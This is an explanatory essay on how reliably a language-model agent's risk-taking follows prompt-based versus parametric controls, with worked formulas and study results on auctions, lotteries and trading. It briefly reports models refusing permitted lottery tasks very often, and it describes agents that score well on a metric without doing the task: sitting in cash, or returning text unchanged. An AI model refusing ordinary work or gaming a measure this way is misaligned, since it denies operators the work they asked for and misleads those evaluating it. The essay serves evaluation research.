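# Controlling a Language Model Agent by Prompt or by Parameter: How Reliably Behaviour Follows

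## Risk profiles and the places where they can be set

A language model is a program that computes, for any piece of text, how likely each possible continuation is. A language model agent is a larger system in which such a model chooses actions, such as placing share orders, editing files or sending emails. An agent's operators, the people who run it, often want to adjust its behaviour without building a new one. They can rewrite the instructions that the model reads or change a number that a program applies. Researchers have begun to measure how faithfully behaviour follows each kind of change. Risk-taking is a good test case because researchers can measure how much risk an agent takes and rank the intended settings from cautious to bold.

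### How an agent comes to act

*From Language to Action*, a review by Chowa, Alvi and colleagues (2025), describes agents as models that observe their environment, make decisions and take actions. In practice, a program runs the model in a loop. It sends the model a text containing instructions and the current situation, such as the prices of five stocks and the cash in an account. The model replies with text. If the reply has the form of an order, such as "buy 200 shares", the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back for the next step. Engineers call any such request, including a database query or a web search, a tool call.

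The text usually opens with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the operator writes, such as "You manage a pension fund and must avoid large losses". Developers train models to give these instructions priority, but the model receives them in the same text as the news, the user's messages and the results of earlier actions, and the surrounding program does not enforce them.

The model's output also involves chance. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A separate routine, the sampler, draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Suppose, for simplicity, that the next token determines the action and that the model gives "buy" a probability of 70% and "hold" 30%. Over many runs from the same starting point, the agent will buy about seven times in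 ten. An agent therefore has a distribution of actions in a given situation, and a new setting changes its behaviour only if that distribution changes.

Samplers also have settings, of which temperature is the best known. The sampler raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to one. At a temperature of 0.6 the 70:30 split becomes roughly 80:20, and above 1 it moves towards an even split. Two other settings discard unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to p. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a stock market with Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, at a temperature of 0.6, a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.95.

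### What a risk profile is

An agent's risk profile is how its choices trade expected gain against the chance and size of loss. The standard tool for describing one is expected utility, where utility measures how desirable an outcome is. Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* calculates an option's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the products, so EU = Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ), where outcome xᵢ has probability pᵢ. An agent that fits the theory picks the option with the highest expected utility.

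A gamble that pays 100 with a probability of 50% and otherwise nothing has an expected value, the average payout over many plays, of 50. If an agent's utility is the square root of the money it receives, the gamble's expected utility is 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. A sure payment of 25 has the same utility, because √25 = 5. Economists call 25 the certainty equivalent of the gamble, and the gap between it and the expected value, here also 25, the risk premium. This agent would prefer a sure 30 to the gamble and the gamble to a sure 20. With a straight-line utility, the certainty equivalent is 50 and the agent is risk-neutral. With utility equal to the square of the money, it is about 71 and the agent is risk-seeking.

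Princeton University's *Risk Aversion* (2009), a set of lecture notes, describes a family of utility curves, u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), in which the coefficient of relative risk aversion, r, sets the attitude to risk. For the gamble above, setting the utility of a sure amount equal to the gamble's expected utility gives a certainty equivalent of 100 × 0.5^(1/(1−r)) when r is below 1. An r of 0 gives 50, an r of 0.5 gives the same 25 as the square root, and an r of 0.75 gives 6.25. In this range r is close to an ideal control, because every increase lowers the sure amount that the agent will accept. But at r = 1 and above, the utility of ending with nothing is minus infinity, so the agent would give up this gamble for any sure payment, however small.

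An operator also has to specify what x stands for. If the agent already holds 1,000 and the square root applies to its total wealth, the same gamble has a certainty equivalent of about 49.4, and the agent looks almost risk-neutral. A curve that matches sensible caution on small trades can also imply absurd caution on large ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* reports a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin that shows this. If an expected-utility maximiser refuses, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, it must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

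Some philosophers object to expected utility theory itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one certain cup to a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other enjoys every cup equally but wants to be sure of getting at least one. The theory has to give both the same utility curve despite their different reasons, so critics such as Lara Buchak add a separate function that weights bad outcomes more heavily. According to Stefánsson, economists have traditionally replied that the theory only needs to represent and predict choices. That reply is mostly good enough for an operator who wants an agent to take smaller risks, because the operator does not need to settle why it does so.

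An alternative to expected utility is conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst share α of outcomes. For the same gamble it is 50 when α is 1, 37.5 when α is 0.8, and zero when α is 0.5 or less. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this measure to scores for generated text, on harmfulness for example, so risk there means a rare and very bad answer.

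Whether a language model has a utility curve at all is an empirical question. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) had six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters choose between pairs of lotteries, and fitted many families of curves to the choices. It treated each choice as partly random. The probability of taking the risky option rises with its advantage in expected utility, and a second number, β, sets how sharply. For example, if the square-root agent is offered a sure 36, the gamble has an expected utility one unit lower. The agent still gambles 27% of the time with β at 1, but less than 1% of the time with β at 5, although its attitude to risk is the same. A utility curve summarised some models' behaviour well and others' poorly. In a task with two options, the best-fitting curve predicted 94% of new choices by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 60% of those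 by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model.

### Where an operator can set the profile

The prompt is the easiest place to set a risk profile. An operator can describe the profile in words ("be cautious"), write a number ("risk tolerance 0.3") or paste in examples of choices that fit it. Each of these is text that affects the action only through the model's interpretation.

A decision rule takes the final choice away from the model. In the simulator that Cao and colleagues built, the model turns news and prices into scores, and a formula outside the model converts the scores into a trade order. The formula includes a risk-damping number that is not part of the model's input, and raising this number makes the trade smaller.

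Temperature and related sampler settings change how often the agent departs from its most likely choice, which is different from how much risk it takes. If the model favours the risky order, a lower temperature makes it choose that order more often.

A model's weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how it turns input into output. Wang and colleagues trained models further on choices generated from a target utility curve. This gave each model a new default risk profile, and a different profile would need another round of training. Liu and colleagues trained a single model with an adjustable risk level. When the model is used, a small network converts the chosen level into a blend of weight changes.

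Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while it processes text. In activation steering, researchers find a direction among these numbers that is associated with, for example, bold rather than cautious answers. A program then multiplies that direction by a steering strength and adds it to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

An operator can rarely choose among all the places where a risk profile can be set. Someone who rents a closed commercial model controls the prompt, the surrounding program and perhaps the temperature, but usually has no access to the activations and little or no ability to train the model further.

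### Exact application and predictable effect

Engineers call a model's weights its parameters, so Liu and colleagues use "parameter-based" only for putting the risk level into the weights rather than the prompt. A wider sense is more useful for comparing controls. In this sense, parametric control is any change of behaviour through a number that a program applies and the model doesn't have to interpret as text. It includes the damping number in a decision rule, the temperature, the steering strength and the adjustable risk level of Liu and colleagues. Prompt-based control covers everything the model must read. Training a model towards one fixed profile fits neither description well, because it leaves the operator with nothing to adjust afterwards.

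On this definition, a number in the prompt is still prompt-based control. "Risk tolerance 0.3" reaches the model as tokens, and no program multiplies anything by 0.3. The model has to infer what the scale is, which end is cautious, and what 0.3 should mean for an order of shares. A setting of 0.4 is not guaranteed to produce more risk than 0.3.

By contrast, if the operator sets a steering strength to 4, the program always multiplies the direction by exactly 4. But no known formula connects that 4 to the number of shares the agent buys, because much of the model's computation comes between them. Only testing will show whether doubling the strength doubles the risk, does nothing or turns the output into nonsense. Temperature has the same limitation, since its effect depends on what the model already favoured.

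A decision rule also lets anyone who has the scores calculate the size of an order before the agent places it, and how that size would change under another setting. Some uncertainty remains, because the scores themselves come from a language model. Still, the rule is applied exactly and has a predictable effect. These are separate properties, and the comparison between prompts and parameters depends on not inferring one from the other, even when a control is numerical.

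### What reliable control requires

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to changed conditions, predictability of failure, and safety, meaning limited harm when something goes wrong. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their measures mostly concern whether an agent completes its task. Control also requires the agent's behaviour to change with its risk profile. An agent that invested 10% of the account under every profile would be perfectly consistent, but changing the profile would have no effect on how much it invested.

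A cautious risk setting should at least produce less risk than a bold one. A stricter requirement is that no single step towards caution should raise the risk. When Cao and colleagues made the written profile for Qwen3-8B more cautious over five levels, average order size generally fell, but it rose at one or more steps in five of the six combinations of simulator and investor type. Their decision rule produced no such reversals.

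An agent should also behave the same way when an instruction is reworded without changing its meaning. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan". Similarly, "avoid large losses" and "keep losses small" should lead to the same distribution of trades. If the risk profile is set by a number in a formula, wording can affect behaviour only through whatever text the model still reads.

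After Wang and colleagues trained models on financial lotteries, the models' answers to a questionnaire about five kinds of risk shifted most on financial questions and much less on ethical, social, recreational and health questions. An operator who tests an agent on lotteries and then deploys it on hospital purchasing should not expect the risk setting to transfer fully.

The profile should also be the same at the hundredth step of a run as at the first. A decision rule has an advantage here because the program applies the number anew at each step, whereas an instruction ends up further back in the text as the run continues.

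Finally, the control must not damage the task. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes miscalibration (too much or too little of the requested change) from side effects (changes nobody requested). It reports side effects across model families, including in strong models. For example, a trading agent set to take less risk might stop analysing the news and leave all its money in cash. This would look like success on the risk measure, even though the agent was no longer doing its job.

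## Stating the intended behaviour and designing the test

An operator who writes "be more cautious" may want smaller orders, fewer orders, safer shares or more cash, and an agent could change any one of these without the others. Before testing a control, the operator has to specify which quantity should change, in which direction, over which settings, and what should stay fixed.

### Turning "be more cautious" into a prediction

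The market test by Cao and colleagues is a good example. They measured the size of each order the agent requested, buy or sell, as a percentage of its wealth. Five written profiles ranged from high risk tolerance to high risk aversion. The agent made ten decisions under each profile, and every decision started from the same market information, cash and holdings. The falsifiable prediction was that the average order would never grow as the profile became more cautious.

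The choice of quantity to measure can change how cautious an agent appears. Suppose an agent with half its wealth in one share reads a cautious profile and sells the whole holding. It has removed its exposure, but a measure of order size that ignores direction would record a very large trade. In a separate experiment, Cao and colleagues had the agent choose a change in its position from nine values between −100 and +100 percentage points, which distinguishes buying from selling. For many operators, the exposure left after the trade would be a better measure than either.

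Keeping the situation fixed is easiest for a single decision. Over a run, a bold agent's early trades change its cash and holdings, so by the tenth step it no longer faces the same choice as a cautious one. Any difference in their behaviour then reflects both the setting and the situations it led to. Single-decision tests avoid this problem, but they cannot show whether a setting still works late in a run.

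### Measuring the untouched agent

The operator should first measure the agent with no risk setting. Otherwise, the operator may credit a cautious profile for caution the agent already had. Repeating the baseline measurement also shows how much the agent's choices vary on their own, and a control has to produce a larger change than that to show an effect.

In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) used lotteries to measure models' default attitudes to risk. In their stability test, a model chose between a gamble that paid 20 play-money tokens or nothing with equal probability and a sure payment of between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers made each of the eleven offers 50 times and estimated the model's certainty equivalent. OpenAI's full-size models became less cautious with each generation tested, scoring 7.57 (GPT-4.1), 9.29 (GPT-5.1) and 9.49 (GPT-5.6).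 The researchers treat 9.49 as risk-neutral although the gamble's expected value is 10, probably because the offers go up in whole tokens. A model that gambles against a sure 9 but accepts a sure 10 therefore switches at about 9.5.

They then varied details that should not matter, including the order of the options, the answer format and the wording (68 variants). The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash hardly changed. Claude Opus 5's shifted by 0.95 tokens with the order of the options, and by 1.46 depending on whether the eleven offers were presented together or in separate conversations. These figures measure spread, so Opus 5 was the less stable model, although the accompanying text describes it as the more stable one. Anyone testing a risk control on Opus 5 with this lottery would need to keep the layout constant, because the effect of a layout change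 could be mistaken for an effect of the control.

Mikaelson and colleagues attribute the stability of newer models to a growing tendency to calculate expected values and choose the option with the larger one. If they are right, a lottery with stated odds partly tests arithmetic. Real trades come without stated odds, and the researchers warn that lottery answers may not predict what a model does as an agent. They also report that Claude Opus 5.5 refused very often. A tester should decide in advance how to count refusals, because discarding them could remove the most cautious responses from the data.

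In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) gave six models and 100 people three tasks in which they had to judge the danger themselves. Participants steered a drone through hidden crosswinds, assigned urgency levels to simulated patients, and divided money among assets of low, medium and high volatility. In each task they rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers sorted into five categories from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (5). The rating matters because the same decision can reflect different attitudes to risk. If two agents both put 20% of their money in the high-volatility asset, the one that rated the market's danger at 80 is bolder than the one that rated it at 30.

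To separate attitude from perception, the researchers fitted an ordered logistic regression:

logit P(Y ≤ k | x) = θₖ − βx

Here x is the danger rating divided by 100, Y is the decision category, θₖ is the cut-off for category k, and logit is the logarithm of the odds. The slope β measures how strongly decisions respond to perceived danger. They used the fitted curve to calculate the expected decision category at every rating, then averaged it over the whole range. The result, a number between 1 and 5, is their measure of risk attitude.

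Each model completed 100 trials per task. Five of the six kept the same order, from cautious to aggressive, in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the most aggressive model with the drone and the most cautious with patients and money. Sun and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a general risk attitude, but the perfect agreement they report depends on leaving Grok 4 out. When all six are included, the rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others is only 0.33, too low to distinguish from chance in a sample that small. The models' order by slope also changed from task to task. They gave their drone ratings after the flight, so they may have been rating how it went. An operator would do better to measure the baseline in the task the agent will perform.

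Researchers can also infer an agent's utility function from its choices. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of nine contracts to write Python code. A correct program earned $1 and a faulty one cost $1. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. The researchers mixed 271 tasks that all the models they originally tested could solve with 193 that none of them could, so that each contract had an even chance of success. They ran 512 such series.

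Suppose a model accepts a contract whenever it puts its chance of success above a threshold p. At exactly p it is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

where w is its profit so far. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so the calculation can start from u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1. If the threshold at zero profit is 70%, then 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × u(−1) = 0, and u(−1) is about −2.3. For this model, losing a dollar counts more than twice as much as gaining one. Repeating the step at other levels of profit gives the rest of the curve. A risk-neutral model would have a threshold of 50% throughout.

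Barkan and colleagues could reproduce most of the models' decisions with one threshold for each level of profit. Every model was risk-averse and overconfident. Overconfidence makes a model accept too many contracts and risk aversion makes it accept fewer, so counting acceptances would reveal neither. As failures accumulated, Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to accept only about half of the contracts, although its stated confidence fell much less. GPT-4.1 barely changed and made almost no profit.

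However, the prompt told even these models to think very carefully and to decline any contract they were not confident about, and some of the measured aversion may come from that instruction. A baseline prompt should describe the task without advising how much risk to take.

### Similar outcomes, different mechanisms

An agent that places small orders may overestimate the danger, or it may judge the danger accurately and require very good odds. These cases can't be distinguished from its orders alone, and a control could change either the agent's estimate of the danger or the odds it requires. If a cautious profile works by making the agent rate every market as dangerous, the orders shrink as intended but the agent's market reports become wrong. Asking the agent to estimate the danger with each decision helps reveal this problem, provided the estimate informs the decision.

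Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, found another way a cautious choice can mislead. They asked 28 models how much they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each ending adds $1 to the expected value (½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + …), so the total is infinite. People still offer only small sums to play, and so did most of the models. At a temperature of 0.7, 26 of them named a finite price, with a median of $10.

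The researchers then limited the game to 20 tosses. This removes the largest prizes, so nobody should pay more for it than for the original. But the limited game has a finite expected value, $21, and 26 of the 28 models bid that amount. Many of them had therefore bid less for the original, even though it is the better game. The models probably calculated the expected value when it was finite and otherwise chose a modest-looking number. A stable aversion to risk can hardly explain this pattern.

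Other variants produced similar breaks. When given $10,000 and 100 plays, 13 models at the same temperature bid $100 per play, the most they could afford. When Huang and colleagues compared a player with $100 to one with $10,000, 13 models bid nearly everything the player had, 10 responded weakly or not at all, and only 5 raised their bids moderately. At a temperature of zero, adding "Imagine you are a human" left 73 of 112 response patterns in the same category.

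Huang and colleagues use human behaviour as their standard, and they infer it from earlier research rather than from people who answered the same prompts. Their method is useful even to an operator who does not care whether an agent's caution resembles a person's, because it changes the situation in a way that should affect the choice in a known direction, then checks whether it does. For a trading agent, a tester could halve the possible gain on a share, keep the possible loss the same, and check that the agent does not buy more.

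### Three tests of a control

The simplest test checks whether an agent responds in the obvious direction in a clear-cut case. In Cao and colleagues' version, an agent should buy when the signals are strongly favourable and sell when they are strongly unfavourable, whatever its risk profile. An operator can also compare the boldest and most cautious settings in the same situation. The right response can be debatable even in a clear-cut case. Cao and colleagues call it irrational that their most cautious agent sold slightly in a strongly rising market, but an agent told to be extremely cautious could reasonably reduce its holdings.

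An ordered response is a stricter requirement because it applies to every setting in between. Suppose the average order is 5, 4, 4.5, 2 and 1% of wealth at five rising levels of caution. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely the ranking of the results matches the ranking of the levels. The tester ranks the average order sizes from smallest to largest, then takes the difference d between each level's number and the rank of its average order size.

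| Level of caution | Mean order (% of wealth) | Rank of order size | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | −4 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 |

With n levels and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared differences add up to 38, so ρ = 1 − 228/120 = −0.9. A perfect response would score −1, because more caution should mean smaller orders. With only five levels, though, a correlation this strong could arise by chance. Five levels can be ranked in 120 ways, and if the setting had no effect and all of these were equally likely, a correlation of at least 0.9 in either direction would still occur about 8% of the time.

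The adjacent inversion rate is the fraction of steps between neighbouring levels at which behaviour moves the wrong way. In the example, only one of the four steps, from 4 to 4.5, goes the wrong way, so the rate is 0.25. An operator who turns a control one notch at a time may care more about this rate than about the correlation, because it measures how often a single notch moves behaviour the wrong way.

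Whether an inversion is real depends on how much the agent's decisions vary under one setting. For K decisions x₁ to x_K with mean x̄, the within-level standard deviation is

s = √(Σ(xₖ − x̄)² / (K − 1))

and the tester can average it over the levels. If s is 1% of wealth and each mean comes from ten decisions, the difference between two means has a standard error of √(2/10), or about 0.45. The rise from 4 to 4.5 could then easily be chance. If s is 0.1, the standard error is about 0.045, and the same rise is almost certainly real. The spread deserves its own place in the results, since a setting can change the average and the variability separately. For example, Wang and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions responded to risk prompts with more extreme but less variable behaviour than the base models they came from.

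Paraphrase invariance requires a comparison of whole distributions, because two prompts can lead to the same average through quite different actions. One prompt might always produce "hold" while another produces "buy" and "sell" equally often. The Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how far apart two distributions p and q are by comparing each with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2:

JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ/mᵢ)

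Suppose an agent buys 80% of the time and holds 20% under one wording, but splits evenly between the two under a paraphrase. The midpoint of these distributions is 65% buy and 35% hold. With natural logarithms, the sum for the first wording is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.65) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.35), or about 0.054, and the sum for the paraphrase is about 0.047. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two sums, about 0.051, or 0.073 bits with base-2 logarithms. It ranges from zero for identical distributions to 0.693, or 1 bit, for distributions with no action in common. Testers need to report the base and whether their software returns the square root of the divergence, as some programs do.

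Two samples from the same prompt will also differ a little, so the test needs a threshold for noise. Cao and colleagues sampled each of 100 prompts 50 times. They split each prompt's 50 answers at random into two halves, calculated the divergence between the halves, and repeated this 100 times. They set the threshold at 0.0484, the 95th percentile of these chance divergences. The example above is just over the threshold in either unit. The violation rate is the share of same-meaning pairs whose divergence exceeds the threshold.

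This threshold is conservative because it comes from samples of 25 answers, while the comparisons between paraphrases use samples of 50, which are less noisy. With two possible actions, about one comparison in twenty would exceed roughly 0.038 (in natural logarithms) by chance with samples of 25, but only about 0.019 with samples of 50. The test will therefore miss some real but modest effects of wording. Cao and colleagues used one threshold for every prompt, so the margin is smaller for prompts that produce a wide variety of actions.

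### Ties, size, calibration and side effects

An agent that invests 10% of its wealth at every level passes the invariance test, since no paraphrase changes the share it invests. Its score for ordered response depends on how the tester treats ties. Its inversion rate is 0, which looks ideal, if only moves in the wrong direction count as inversions, but 1 if ties also count. Spearman's correlation is undefined because all the results have the same rank.

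Cao and colleagues' printed formula counts ties as inversions, yet they report an inversion rate of zero for a decision rule that assigned ten risk levels to nine actions. At least two levels must have shared an action, so the reported rate evidently excludes ties. Reporting ties separately would avoid the ambiguity.

The rank-based measures also ignore the size of the response. Average orders of 5.04, 5.03, 5.02, 5.01 and 5.00% of wealth would give a perfect correlation and no inversions, but no operator would notice the difference between the settings. Comparing the gap between the two ends of the scale with the standard deviation within each level shows whether the control has a useful range.

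An agent can rank the levels perfectly and still miss its targets. Doubling every result in the earlier example would leave both the correlation and the inversion rate unchanged. If the operator wanted 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1%, the results of 5, 4, 4.5, 2 and 1% have an average error of 0.3 percentage points, all of it from the middle level. Calculating this error requires a stated target for each level, which an instruction such as "be somewhat cautious" does not supply.

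*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* gives formulas that separate missed targets from unwanted changes. It treats the starting point, the target and the result as points in a space with one dimension for each measured property. Miscalibration is the part of the error along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change. Side effects are the part of the error at right angles to that direction, divided by the size of the actual change.

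Suppose an operator scores an agent's risk and the thoroughness of its research from 0 to 1, and wants to cut risk from 0.8 to 0.4 while keeping research at 0.5. The agent ends up at 0.5 on risk and 0.2 on research. Risk is 0.1 away from its target, out of a requested change of 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.25. Research has fallen by 0.3, and the total movement is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42, so the side-effect score is about 0.71. If the operator had measured only risk, the control would have seemed fairly accurate.

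The paper applies these measures to rewritten text, using 64 source texts and 32 goals for each, covering reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Moving from the 8-billion to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 reduced median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.455, but side effects remained severe. Even Llama-3.3-70B, which had the fewest side effects, had a median side-effect score of 0.718. When prompted only to make a text harder to read, it tended to make the text more formal as well. These models date from 2025 or earlier and the task is far from trading, so the numbers may not carry over to current agents. Testers should still read the two scores together, because in a simpler version of the task Llama-3.1-8B returned the source text unchanged for 13% of the prompts, which guarantees a perfect score on side effects.

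The operator also has to choose a sensible target, and more caution is not always better. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, represent this with an ideal band. An agent's probability of success on a task is

P = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is its level of risk aversion, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The number a sets how steeply success falls off at the edges, and A scales the peak to 1. One of their examples offers $10 for certain, $30 with a probability of 50%, or $500 with a probability of 1%. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so an agent can fail by being too timid or too reckless. The researchers found that levels estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks they had held back. A control can thus respond in perfect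 order while the operator's chosen setting lies outside the band that the task requires.

The untouched agent is again the natural comparison for side effects. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) subtract a modified model's score from the untouched model's score on the same prompts, so a positive difference means damage. They measure fluency, knowledge, mathematics, refusals, social bias and truthfulness, among other things, at a range of steering strengths. On two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, side effects generally grew with the intended effect, so a control that does no harm at a mild setting may do harm at a strong one. An operator of a trading agent could apply the same method by recording, at every risk level, how accurately the agent summarises the news, how often it completes its task and how often it refuses to act.

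## Writing the risk profile as an instruction

Rewriting the system prompt takes minutes and works on any model, including closed commercial ones, so it is usually the first control an operator tries. The operator can write the risk profile as an adjective, a persona, an example of a choice, or a statement of what each outcome is worth. These forms differ mainly in how much the model has to infer.

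### Adjectives, personas, examples and payoffs

An adjective such as "risk-averse" is short and fits any task, but it doesn't specify how averse the agent should be or what aversion means for a particular decision. A persona describes a character who would behave as the operator wants. Models have learned from a great deal of text about people, so a persona may bring habits that an operator would struggle to list, some of which may be unwelcome.

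A calibrated example gives a single choice that fits the profile. "You would pay $5 for a coin toss worth $0 or $10" describes risk neutrality, because $5 is the expected value. A price of $4 describes mild risk aversion, and $6 a mild taste for risk. In the family of utility curves described earlier, these prices correspond to r of about 0.24 and −0.36. The operator can then calculate what the same profile implies for other gambles. For example, an agent that pays $4 for the coin toss should pay $16 for a 25% chance of $100, well below the expected $25. But one example fixes only one point on the curve, and a different family of curves through that point would give a different price for the second gamble.

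Stated payoffs do without a character altogether. Suppose the prompt offers an agent 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining, and a loss of L points for a wrong answer. If the agent's chance of being right is p, answering is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive when

p > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above 50%. With a penalty of 3 the threshold is 75%, and with a penalty of 9 it is 90%. The operator asks for more caution by raising the penalty, and knows exactly which answers a risk-neutral agent should withhold. The weakness is that the agent has to estimate its chance of being right well, and then answer only when that chance is above the threshold.

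### Risk instructions in auctions and school choice

*Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) tested the coin-toss instructions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. All four are far behind the leading models of late 2026. The researchers chose them because they still made enough mistakes to study.

In the first task, three agents bid for an item in a sealed auction. Each agent knows what the item is worth to it, a whole number of dollars from 0 to 49. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Under this rule the best bid is always the item's value. Suppose the item is worth $30 to an agent. If the best rival bid is $25, a bid of $30 wins and gains $5, while a bid of $24 misses that gain. If the best rival bid is $35, only a bid of at least $35 could win, and winning would cost the agent $5. A bid of $30 can never lose money, so a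 cautious agent has no reason to bid less, and a bold agent has no reason to bid more because the extra wins would never be profitable. An agent that understood the auction would therefore bid the same under every risk instruction.

With no risk instruction, bids averaged $2.67 below value across the four models. The risk-averse instruction increased this shortfall to $4.71, and the risk-neutral one reduced it to $1.82. Zhu and colleagues also measured the average distance between bid and value in either direction. Under the risk-averse instruction this was also $4.71, so almost no agent bid above its value. All four models moved further from the right bid under that instruction, but the change was not significant in a stricter test that treated each model as a single observation.

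The risk-seeking instruction had its largest effect on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose average bid went from $0.49 below value to $8.40 above it. Yet the average distance from value across all four models rose only from $3.20 to $3.49, so the other three must have bid closer to value. If each model made a similar number of bids, the average distance for those three fell from about $3.60 to less than $2. They normally bid too low, and the instruction to be bold partly corrected that. These opposite effects largely cancel out in the pooled average, so an operator should test the model that will run the agent.

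In the second task, four students each submitted a ranking of four schools. Every school provisionally accepts the applicant with the highest priority, and a rejected student moves on to the next school on their list. Rejection doesn't reduce a student's chances at the next school, so an honest ranking is again the best choice for everyone. Zhu and colleagues measured error as the share of school pairs that an agent ranked in a different order from its own stated preferences. A ranking of four schools contains six pairs, so the baseline error of 4.2% amounts to about one wrong pair in every four rankings. Under the risk-averse instruction, the error was 18.8%, or slightly more than one wrong pair per ranking. The risk-neutral and risk-seeking instructions also increased the error, but by less.

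Both numbers measure mistakes in tasks where attitude to risk should make no difference, not how much risk the agents took. A cautious applicant might move a safe school up the list. That would be sensible in an admissions system where a rejection uses up time while other schools fill their places, but here it doesn't protect the applicant from anything. Likewise, an operator who adds "be risk-averse" to a purchasing agent's prompt could get low bids that lose good purchases without avoiding any loss.

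Describing the payoffs worked much better than describing an attitude. When the prompt explained that a bid determines whether the agent wins, not what it pays, the average distance between bid and value fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Setting out the winning and losing cases one by one reduced it to $1.29. Both improvements fell just short of statistical significance after correction for all twenty prompts. In the school task, explaining that a rejection only redirects an applicant cut the error from 4.2% to 0.2%.

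Zhu and colleagues also tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Under the standard rules, these models' bids were on average only 3 cents from value, but they report no tests of these models with risk instructions. A model that can work out the right bid might ignore a risk attitude that is irrelevant to it, or it might follow the instruction anyway.

### When a cautious instruction changes nothing

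In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025) had agents act as the seller in an auction, where caution does have a meaning. The seller sets a reserve price from 0 to 100, below which it will not sell. A high reserve can force a lone keen buyer to pay more, but it can also leave the item unsold. The researchers ran 40 agents on each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 60 rounds, and told the agents the profit after every round.

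A risk-seeking instruction raised the reserve prices, while a risk-averse one left them close to their level without a risk instruction. Feng and colleagues conclude that the models are conservative by default, and a comparison with the most profitable reserves gives this some support. The reserve with the highest expected profit is about 42 under one of the study's two distributions of buyers' limits and about 63 under the other, but without a risk instruction the models set average reserves of only 16 to 23.

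However, a low price can also come from a poor understanding of auctions, and for much of the experiment further caution would have achieved little. With ten buyers, a reserve of 20 leaves the item unsold only about once in 200 auctions, even under the less favourable distribution. Whatever the reason, only one of the two instructions had much effect compared with the baseline. An operator who compared only the cautious and bold settings would see a clear difference and might credit both instructions.

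When the same models had to decide how many newspapers to stock before knowing the demand, they ordered more under the risk-seeking instruction and less under the risk-averse one. The wording may explain the contrast with the auction. The newspaper instruction described a cautious manager as preferring "to under-order", so the model only had to follow it. The auction instruction used the phrase "lower-risk reservation prices", and the model had to work out which prices those were. An instruction that names the action is easier to follow, but an operator would have to write a new one for every kind of decision.

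In the auction, the prompt also included an instruction for every agent to maximise its total profit. This objective differs from avoiding risk, and combining the two was left to the model. Operators can easily create the same conflict by adding a line about caution to a prompt that already has an instruction to seek the best returns.

Feng and colleagues found the agents' behaviour very stable. Repeated runs had correlations above 0.99, and changes in temperature made little difference. This stability is useful, but it means only that an instruction will have the same effect next time, even if that effect is too small or in the wrong place.

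### Personas that rank correctly and miss the target

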